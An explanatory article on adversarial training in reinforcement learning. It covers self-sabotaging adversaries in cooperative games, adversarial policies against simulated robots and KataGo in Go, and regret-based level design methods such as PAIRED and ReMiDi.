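# Self-sabotage by adversaries in reinforcement learning, and the penalties and constraints used against it

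## Why an adversary can gain by spoiling the game

In reinforcement learning, an agent self-sabotages when it lowers another agent's reward by acting against its own interest in the game they share. This happens when researchers train one agent, the adversary, to make another agent, the victim, score as badly as possible, either to find the victim's weaknesses or to give it harder practice. The adversary often learns something easier than a real attack. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. The adversary learned to block the plate dispenser, so both players scored zero however well the other cook played.

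### Policies, rewards and kinds of game

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

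The standard model for two agents is the two-player Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this model to attack simulated robots. They froze the victim's policy, as a company might freeze a model before deploying it. A frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's weights, but it does need to play against the victim many times. In adversarial training, by contrast, the victim keeps learning while the adversary attacks.

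Write $U_v(\pi_v, \pi_a)$ for the victim's expected return when the victim follows policy $\pi_v$ and the adversary follows $\pi_a$. The usual adversarial objective is

$$\min_{\pi_a} U_v(\pi_v, \pi_a),$$

and a victim that is still learning maximises the same quantity. The adversary's own reward in the game appears nowhere in this objective. How much that matters depends on the game. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, as in Overcooked. A general-sum game is any game at all, with rewards that need be neither opposed nor equal.

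An adversary is useful in a cooperative game because self-play can miss weaknesses there. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it trained with. In a zero-sum game, each copy gains from the other's mistakes, so self-play keeps exposing weaknesses. In a cooperative game, a mistake lowers both copies' scores, so they learn to avoid each other's weak spots. Such agents can do very well together and then fail in cross-play, which means testing agents together that trained separately. Lauffer and colleagues wanted the pressure to find faults that zero-sum play provides in games where self-play does not supply it, and the obvious way to get it is to add an agent whose goal is to lower its partner's score.

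### One bad column

A small common-payoff game from the same paper shows the problem. The victim chooses the row, the adversary chooses the column, and both players receive the number in the cell.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the victim plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Its expected return is $p$ against C, $1-p$ against D, and −1 against E. Neither $p$ nor $1-p$ can fall below zero, so an adversary that minimises the victim's return plays E whatever the victim does. Against E, the victim cannot improve its return by changing $p$.

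If column E is deleted and the same training is run, a victim that always plays A meets an adversary that plays D. The victim earns 0 and can improve by playing B more often. Its best guarantee comes from playing each row half the time, which secures 0.5 against either remaining column. In the two-column game, the adversary therefore helps by pushing the victim towards a policy that copes with both kinds of partner. Restoring column E, which no sensible teammate would ever choose, removes that benefit entirely.

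An agent's incentive in the underlying game is to maximise its own reward, but an optimisation problem often gives it other goals. Lauffer and colleagues call it self-sabotage when the resulting policies "act against [their] own incentive in the underlying game" (Definition 3.1).

The wording leaves some room for argument about column D. Against a victim that plays A, an adversary earns 0 by playing D and 1 by playing C, so D also reduces the adversary's own reward. Yet a reasonable partner would play D with a victim that chose B. D differs from E because D is a best response to B, meaning that no other policy earns more against B. E is not a best response to any policy, since C always earns at least 0. Lauffer and colleagues count an adversary as rational if its policy is a best response to at least one policy the other player could have. The test has to be this lenient because an adversary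 required to do as well as it could against its actual victim would simply cooperate.

### Why the problem disappears in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the adversary's expected return $U_a$ is the negative of the victim's, and the argument takes two lines:

$$U_a(\pi_v, \pi_a) = -U_v(\pi_v, \pi_a)$$

$$\arg\min_{\pi_a} U_v(\pi_v, \pi_a) = \arg\max_{\pi_a} U_a(\pi_v, \pi_a)$$

The policy that hurts the victim most also earns the adversary the most reward. It is a best response to the victim's current policy, so the adversary is not acting against its own interest, even if its play looks strange.

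The University of British Columbia lecture slides *Minmax and Maxmin* distinguish a player's minmax strategy, which punishes the other player as hard as possible, from its maxmin strategy, which secures the player's own best guaranteed payoff. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem implies that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the lowest payoff to which one player can hold the other equals the highest payoff the other can guarantee itself. A player can then punish its opponent and protect itself with the same strategy. In the three-column game, the two strategies differ. The column player's punishing strategy is E, which holds both players to −1, and its protective strategy is an even mixture of C and D, which guarantees it 0.5.

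Planning for the worst-case opponent makes sense when that opponent profits from the victim's losses. The Alignment Forum post *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* argues for such planning on that assumption, and notes that the argument does not carry over to other games, where players are not generally trying to minimise each other's reward. E is a partner with no reason to exist, even if a victim worries about it.

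The argument holds only if the rewards are exactly opposed, which is not true of every competitive game. Two drivers racing for the same gap are competing, but a crash is bad for both. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for a related reason. They wrote that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games like driving, so a successful attack does not necessarily reveal a fault in the victim.

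In a general-sum game, an adversary that only minimises the victim's reward may or may not sabotage itself. Lauffer and colleagues give the example of chicken, in which each player either yields or drives on. If both yield, they get 0 each; if only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1; if neither yields, both get −10. Driving on always hurts the victim more than yielding does, so the adversary drives on. A learning victim responds by yielding, and the adversary gets 1, its best outcome in the game. Here, minimising the victim's reward leads to rational play. (Against a frozen victim that never yields, the same choice would give the adversary −10.) In another of the paper's games, the players would like to coordinate but prefer different meeting points, and an extra action gives both of them −1. There the adversary chooses the extra action. The result depends on whether the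 game contains a move that hurts the victim more than any move a self-interested player would make.

### Sabotage, impossible tasks and strange wins

When an adversary wins in a way that looks like cheating, several different things could be happening. In self-sabotage, the adversary gives up its own reward in the underlying game to take reward from the victim. The blocked plate dispenser is an example.

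An adversary can also spoil the game by making the task impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied adversaries that build mazes for a learning agent. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's return, it has an incentive to wall off the goal. This is hard to call self-sabotage, because the adversary does not play in the maze and has no score there to sacrifice. Regret, the best score achievable in a situation minus the score the agent achieved there, accounts for impossible tasks. If a maze has no route to the goal, both scores are zero, so the regret is zero.

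Column E combines self-sabotage with an impossible task, but another common-payoff game in Lauffer and colleagues separates the two. The adversary has one action that pays both players 1 whatever the victim does, and two others that pay both players 0.9 if the victim matches them and 0 if it does not. The plain adversary switches between the two 0.9 actions, trying to cause a mismatch. This is self-sabotage, because the first action always pays the adversary more. The task is still possible, because a victim that matched would earn 0.9. That makes the victim's regret after a mismatch 0.9, so a check for zero regret alone would miss this adversary.

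In one of the contests that Gleave and colleagues studied, a simulated robot must stop another from reaching a finish line, and the adversary usually wins while lying on the ground. This is strange, but it isn't self-sabotage, because the game is zero-sum and winning this way is fully in the adversary's interest. A sturdier victim could easily have won, so the attack reveals a weakness in the victim.

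### Why training finds the spoiling move early and stops there

Spoiling a game usually takes very little skill. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) tests for self-sabotage in a simple, bounded world of moving particles. An agent that crosses the boundary ends the episode, so the quickest way to ruin a partner's score is to leave at once. An untrained agent moving at random will probably cross the boundary occasionally, and reinforcement learning needs only a few such accidents to learn from. The experimenters chose this world partly because self-sabotage is hard to define in more complex cooperative games, where an incompetent partner can look much like a malicious one.

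The spoiling move, E, also works against every victim, so the adversary can use it without knowing anything about its victim, and it keeps working when the victim adapts. In the three-column game, D hurts a victim that plays A but helps one that plays B, so the adversary has to learn something about its victim before it can use D well. If the victim is learning too, D stops working as soon as the victim adapts. Longer training will not move the adversary from E to a more interesting strategy, because E is the true minimum of its objective.

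Lauffer and colleagues show the same thing in a grid game called STORM, in which two agents gather red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet if the coins drawn from their collections match in colour. In their version, the agents cannot see each other's position. They attacked seven victims trained by different methods, whose rewards ranged from 0 to 0.98 by the end of training. The plain adversary learned almost immediately to collect no coins, so all seven victims scored 0.0 against it and the attack could not distinguish good partners from bad ones.

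Spoiling the game can also stop a victim that is still learning from improving. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the returns that follow different actions, so it learns nothing when every action leads to the same return. In the three-column game, the victim's return against E is −1 for every value of $p$, so its slope with respect to $p$ is zero and the update has no direction. Dennis and colleagues saw this in practice with a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary applied extra twisting forces to the robot's joints, under a cap that rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the cap was gone, the adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward dropped to zero for the rest of training.

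In STORM, the victim that trained against a plain adversary finished with a reward of 0.0, and it scored 0.0 again when Lauffer and colleagues paired it with a milder adversary restricted to rational play. A victim trained only by self-play scored 0.96 against the same kind of attack. STORM is a single small game in which doing nothing is enough to reduce the score to its minimum. Still, the training meant to make the victim robust left it far worse off than no adversarial training.

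## Strange wins in zero-sum games: fallen robots and early passes in Go

The two best-studied cases of strange wins in zero-sum games come from simulated robots and computer Go. In both, researchers trained an adversary against a strong, frozen victim, and it won while playing badly by ordinary standards. The researchers also checked whether a broken game or a loophole in the scoring could explain the wins, and these checks are more instructive than the win rates.

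### Robots that win lying down

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of robot contests in MuJoCo, a simulator of how jointed bodies move and collide. You Shall Not Pass is the finish-line contest mentioned earlier, between a humanoid runner and a humanoid blocker. In Sumo, two robots in a ring each try to topple the other or push it out. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The robots learned by self-play, each practising against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. In Sumo, robots that practised only against the newest version did worse.

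Gleave and colleagues used these robots as the victims. The robots had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps, each a single round of observing and acting. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The adversary received one reward at the end of each episode, positive if it won and negative if it lost or tied.

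In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lay in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of episodes this way, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary also stayed on the ground in Kick and Defend.

### Could the runner still have won?

If the fallen body made the finish line unreachable, the 86% win rate wouldn't be evidence of a weakness in the runner. Or the runner might be unable to deal with any opponent on the floor, in which case any limp body would beat it. Gleave and colleagues tested this second explanation with two untrained opponents, one that applied no force to its joints and one that moved at random. Each won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo. So the runner copes well with odd opponents in general, and it took training to find the postures that bring it down. The test is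 much less conclusive in Kick and Defend, where the same opponents won 30% to 50% of the time against some victims, presumably because the kicker often missed without any help.

To test whether the adversary was physically in the way, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent, replacing only its observations of the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of an episode. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of episodes. If the adversary had been obstructing the track, it should have stopped a blind runner at least as often as a sighted one. The path to the finish line was open, and the sighted runner fell because of how it reacted to what it observed.

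Unlike a victim facing column E, the runner had a simple winning policy available, which was to ignore the blocker, but that policy works badly against normal opponents. Nobody can rank these policies from best to worst, because the adversary beats the sighted runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the sighted runner does better than the blinded one against normal opponents.

Retraining the runner also tests whether the adversary merely spoils the game, because a spoiled game would leave the runner nothing to learn. When Gleave and colleagues continued the runner's training against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. One retrained against a random mix of the two kept more of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to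 57%.

They then attacked the retrained runners with new adversaries, which won at least as often as the original had by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Tripping is a recognisable way to block a runner, so retraining seems to have removed the confusion and left a more physical weakness. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so that weakness had probably been there from the start. The experiment covered only one round of retraining, so it doesn't show whether more rounds would eventually stop the attacks.

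### What counts as a win

The proof that zero-sum games exclude self-sabotage needs exactly opposed rewards, which Bansal and colleagues did not use. In Sumo, the winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, but both players received −1000 for a draw. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stopped the runner received +1000 if it was standing at the end and 0 if it wasn't, while the runner received −1000 either way. A successful goalkeeper received an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing on its feet. Bansal and colleagues added those bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

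The rule for draws in Sumo could have rewarded an adversary for sabotaging itself, even though the game looks competitive. The victim gets −1000 for a draw or a loss, so an adversary that only minimises the victim's reward values a draw as much as a win. According to a footnote in Gleave and colleagues, the original contest ended in a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. An adversary could therefore have dropped to the floor at once, leaving both players with −1000 however well the victim wrestled.

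Gleave and colleagues avoided the problem by training the adversary on its own result, with a tie counting against it. They also changed the rule about falls so that a player wins by staying on its feet after the opponent falls, with or without contact. They wanted to allow attacks that work purely through what the victim observes, and the old rule would have turned those wins into ties.

Lying down now meant losing a Sumo match immediately, so the adversary knelt in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less than the best normal opponents. The attack method was therefore much less effective when the rules left it few postures to use.

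In You Shall Not Pass the change went the other way, because Gleave and colleagues let the blocker win whenever the runner failed to arrive, even if the blocker had fallen. Under the 2017 payoffs, an adversary that never stood up would have earned 0 in 86% of episodes and −1000 in the other 14%, for an average of −140. A normal blocker that won 47% of the time and was always standing at the end of those wins would have averaged −60. The strategy that nearly doubled the win rate would therefore have scored slightly worse, and training might well have produced a different one. The runner has the same weakness under either rule, but the rule determines whether training gives an adversary much reward for exploiting it.

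The adversary did far worse in Sumo when four-legged "ant" robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The adversary controls 24 joint positions as a humanoid and 15 as an ant. But an ant is also much harder to topple, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. Bansal and colleagues had already noticed that an ant moving at random is a decent opponent in a small ring, while a humanoid moving at random falls within a few steps.

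### A Go program that passes too soon

The robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might only have reflected low skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo as the victim. It was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it plays far better than any person.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning. It normally combines the network with a tree search that looks ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo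 plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits.

Their adversary could send positions to KataGo's network and read its output but could not see its weights. It used this access to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. Against KataGo without search, the first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

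The adversary played Go very badly, securing one corner and leaving stray stones around the rest of the board, which KataGo mostly controlled. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scored it as a win for the adversary.

The adversary won because of how the game was scored. When two people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. The match used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board automatically. This version removes stray stones only from areas that are provably safe even if their owner never plays another move. The adversary's corner counted because it had no KataGo stones in it, but KataGo's much larger area didn't count because it still had some of the adversary's stones in it.

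In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and played on and won in the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points. KataGo was actually one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points.

### Was the early pass a technicality?

A human might well have passed in the same position, because under human rules the game was already won. Some observers therefore suspected that KataGo was following human custom and had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo had also trained under a range of rules, with each game's rules given to the network as an input, and the rules used in these matches were at least as common in training as any others. The researchers say it lost under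 the rules "it was both trained and configured to use".

That answers the objection that the researchers used rules unfamiliar to KataGo. It doesn't make the attack important to someone who uses KataGo under human rules, where it would easily win from the same position. But the adversary left KataGo able to win by playing on, and KataGo sometimes did. A little search also protected KataGo. When the adversary used more compute to model KataGo's search more accurately, it won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it couldn't exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

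The Go researchers also tried untrained opponents, much as Gleave and colleagues had with the robots. One placed stones at random and another played random moves as near the edge of the board as possible. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to both, so exposing its weakness hardly required a trained adversary. The newer network lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge player. The simple players' wins over the newer network came mostly from the bonus points White receives for moving second, whereas the trained adversary won with either colour and often by more than 50 points.

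As a defence, Wang and colleagues let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was provably its own, by which point a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, which confirms that the early pass had caused KataGo's earlier defeats. The defence weakened KataGo only slightly. Without search, the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified one.

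The patch created a new weakness, though. Go has standoffs called seki, in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass eventually has to move there. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the original. These wins look more like a technicality than the early-pass wins did, because the researchers' own patch had forbidden the correct move, which was to pass.

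### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the modified program. It first played weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search as it began to win. The resulting attack wins by capturing stones rather than by exploiting passes. The adversary places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. A human would see the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

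David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggests that information about a group's liberties may travel around the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found unusual activity in a few parts of the network when it processed rings, but this doesn't confirm Wu's hypothesis.

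Search helped much less than it had against the pass attack. The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. It won 97.3% against the unmodified program at 4,096 visits, so the patch didn't cause these losses. At ten million visits, where a single move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

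The adversary remained a poor player. A public version played over 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues had been looking for this kind of circle, in which a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. If the adversary had beaten KataGo by becoming better at Go, it wouldn't have lost to beginners.

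A person can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available on KGS at the time. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose. Pelrine also used the attack to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits. The trained adversary did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

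The technicality objection does not apply to the cyclic attack. The attack captures KataGo's stones, so the result does not depend on an agreement about which stones are dead. Pelrine's wins also make it hard to dismiss the attack as a freak sequence of moves that only an optimiser could find.

### Retraining Go programs against the attacks

In December 2022 Wu began to train KataGo on the weakness. About 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

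Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up with a broader test of defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had continued Wu's training on hand-picked positions. They also put another KataGo network through nine rounds in which an adversary and a victim took turns to train against each other. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. New adversaries beat all of them:

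| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
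| Program with a different network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The last program trained for a comparatively short time, and the cost of attacking it includes training the original cyclic adversary from which the new one started.)

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the recapture would illegally repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a marker for moves that are illegal for this reason. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another cyclic adversary, which produced the May 2024 result.

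The nine-round experiment addressed a question Gleave and colleagues had left open after a single round. In each round the victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. Unlike the plain adversary in STORM, these adversaries clearly gave their victims something to learn, but the lessons were narrow. Each new adversary changed the size or place of the ring, or the small group inside it, in ways a human would barely notice, and the victim's defence failed again.

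The final victim had gained some protection. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the extra training had also made the victim worse at ordinary Go. The KataGo network it started from won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Generating the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim to resist them.

KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make large rings hard to recognise. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against Go professionals, but the cyclic attack still worked. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.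 This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although a much larger transformer might do better.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes this weakness. Self-play exposes only the mistakes that one of the copies finds, and two copies with the same blind spot may never build the ring of stones that would reveal it. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these experiments tested it by training a program of similar strength without self-play. The researchers suggest methods that maintain a varied population of opponents as one alternative.

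The newest KataGo network in the study, from May 2024, had trained on cyclic positions for about 1.4 years, yet it lost 75% of games to the latest adversary at 4,096 visits. Another group's program from the same year, ResTNet, combined convolutions with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable. These results don't cover later networks, but they show that the programs of 2024 were far worse at defending against these attacks than an amateur, who can do so virtually every time. To stop most of the cyclic attacks, a player only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

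## Level designers that build unsolvable mazes

An adversary that designs the levels in which a victim trains can often make them unwinnable before the first move, whereas an adversary in Go can't because it has to follow the rules. Dennis and colleagues named this kind of training unsupervised environment design. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program fills them in to produce levels. Developers hope the victim will then cope with levels that none of them thought of.

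The simplest program fills in the open features at random, a method called domain randomisation. But random walls rarely form anything like a maze, so the victim gets little practice at solving one. A minimax designer is instead trained by reinforcement learning to make the victim score as badly as possible.

In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the designer works on a 13 by 13 grid. It places the victim, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time. The victim sees only a small patch of the maze. If it reaches the goal on step $M$ of a maximum of $T$, it earns $1 - 0.9M/T$, and otherwise it earns nothing.

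A level designer trained to minimize the victim's return can wall off the goal, which guarantees a return of zero, the lowest possible. If the goal is in a corner, two walls are enough. A hard but solvable maze can also keep the return at zero, but only until the victim learns to solve it, whereas walling off the goal works however much the victim learns.

### How PAIRED rewards the designer

Rewarding the designer with regret would remove this incentive, but calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows for a maze that the designer has only just built. Dennis and colleagues estimate that score with a second maze-solving agent, the antagonist, which is on the designer's side. They call the victim the protagonist, and the whole method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. Each round of training has four steps:

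1. The designer builds a maze.
2. The victim and the antagonist each attempt it several times, separately.
3. The program subtracts the victim's average return from the antagonist's best return. The result is the estimated regret.
4. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, the victim receives its negative, and all three update their policies.

Suppose each agent has 250 steps to find the goal. The table compares what the two kinds of designer would earn from five mazes.

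| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Victim's average return | Minimax designer's reward | PAIRED designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents always take 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Antagonist takes 100 steps; victim succeeds once in four attempts, in 200 steps | 0.64 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Antagonist takes 50 steps; victim always fails | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
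| Antagonist takes 200 steps; victim always fails | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The minimax designer gets its maximum reward from a maze with a walled-off goal, while the PAIRED designer gets none. In the last two rows, the victim fails both mazes, but the PAIRED designer gets more reward from the one with the shorter route because the antagonist finishes it faster. The PAIRED designer therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the victim can't yet solve. Once the victim learns to solve that maze, the reward disappears and the designer has to find a harder one.

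Dennis and colleagues also prove that the victim's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the victim can't improve on its own and the designer and antagonist can't improve even by changing together. At such an equilibrium, if every success scores well above every failure and some policy solves every solvable level, the victim will solve every solvable level too. Minimax training has no such guarantee. In one of their examples with two levels, policy A scores 0 in both, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Minimax training selects A because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret selects B because it falls short of the best achievable score by at most 1, while A falls short by 100 in the first level.

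These statements describe the end point of training, and nothing guarantees that three neural networks learning at once will reach it. Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea beyond mazes, using regret to train adversarial partners and combining PAIRED with a rationality constraint.

### What PAIRED achieved

The PAIRED designer began with short routes and few walls and gradually made its mazes harder. Victims trained on the minimax designer's mazes ended up solving mazes no more complex than those solved by victims trained on random mazes, even when Dennis and colleagues used a population of minimax designers.

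The victims then attempted hand-built mazes that none of them had seen, with 50 attempts per method on each maze. In a level called Labyrinth, PAIRED victims reached the goal in 40% of attempts, minimax victims in 10% and victims of random levels in none. In another called Maze, PAIRED victims succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. PAIRED did best, but its victims still failed most of the time on the hardest tests.

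The hopping robot that collapsed under a full-strength minimax adversary did better with PAIRED. The designer applied the same twisting forces to the victim and the antagonist, so the designer gained nothing from forces that made both fail. The task stayed feasible without a cap on the designer's strength, and the robot handled changes in mass and friction better.

PAIRED removes the reward for impossible mazes, but this doesn't help if the designer produces almost nothing else. In an alternative set-up, the designer chose what to put in each square of the grid in turn. Victims trained this way solved mazes with an average route of about 2 squares, compared with about 15 in the usual set-up. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained designer filled the grid with so many walls that neither agent could reach the goal. Every estimate of regret would then have been zero, so the designer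 would have had nothing to learn from.

### When the estimate of regret is poor

PAIRED can identify a maze as solvable only if the antagonist solves it. If the antagonist stops improving, every maze beyond its ability gives the designer zero reward, just as an impossible maze does. Dennis and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing the best agent in a population with the average one, and by letting two agents swap roles depending on which was doing better. Both versions did worse than the original, perhaps because the designer could no longer coordinate with a fixed antagonist.

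A more direct solution, used by a method called FARR, is to train a new agent on each level until it performs as well as possible. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires a lot of training when a level takes many attempts to learn.

Many later methods dropped the trained designer. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores them and trains the victim on the high-scoring ones. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels that scored well. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that these methods generally beat trained designers. One reason is that a designer places dozens of objects before it receives any reward, so it struggles to learn which ones mattered.

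PLR and ACCEL still need a substitute for regret, and they usually compute one from the victim's own results. One common score, MaxMC, is the highest return the victim has achieved in a level minus its current estimate of the return there. Another, positive value loss, measures how often and how far the victim's returns exceed its estimates. Both scores tend to be low for levels the victim has never solved, which filters out most impossible levels.

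The scores also let in many levels that the victim has already mastered. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the scores on 2,500 levels for a simulated wheeled robot, spread evenly from levels the victim never solved to levels it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the victim's success rate and did not pick out the levels it solved only sometimes. Positive value loss picked out those levels, but only weakly. With MaxMC, the victim could already solve an average of 84% of the levels that PLR stored for practice and 97% of those that ACCEL stored.

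### Levels whose regret cannot fall

Even a perfect measure of regret can lead to bad training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a designer that can choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the victim can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so it can only guess, and its average reward across both versions is at best 0. A policy given the goal's location would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and further training can't reduce it.

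The ordinary mazes give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, even though the victim has nothing more to learn from them and may still do very badly in ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A check for unsolvable levels wouldn't catch the T-maze, because it is solvable.

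One test of this used PLR with exact regret in place of the usual estimates. The victim trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones. In another test, the victim had to find the one correct lever among 64. The designer could hide the answer, which also made the stakes ten times higher. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while regret can never exceed 2 when the answer is visible. The PLR victim trained almost entirely with hidden answers, and it still chose more or less at random when the answer was visible.

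Their remedy, ReMiDi, runs the regret game several times. After the first run, it sets aside the levels the designer chose, along with any the victim can't tell apart from them, and runs the game again on the rest. In later runs it changes the victim's behaviour only in situations that can't arise in the earlier levels, so the victim keeps what it has learned. The ReMiDi victim always chose the right lever when it could see the answer. On a simulated four-legged robot, ReMiDi scored 257 and PLR scored −50.

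Beukman and colleagues built these tests to produce stagnation, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In those benchmarks, one policy can often do well on every level, and rough estimates of regret also make the designer less likely to keep choosing the same few levels. ReMiDi also requires information about which levels the victim can tell apart, which may be impractical to get in a more complicated environment.

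### Rewarding levels that the victim sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a score they call learnability. If the victim solves a level with probability $p$, the level's score is

$$p(1-p).$$

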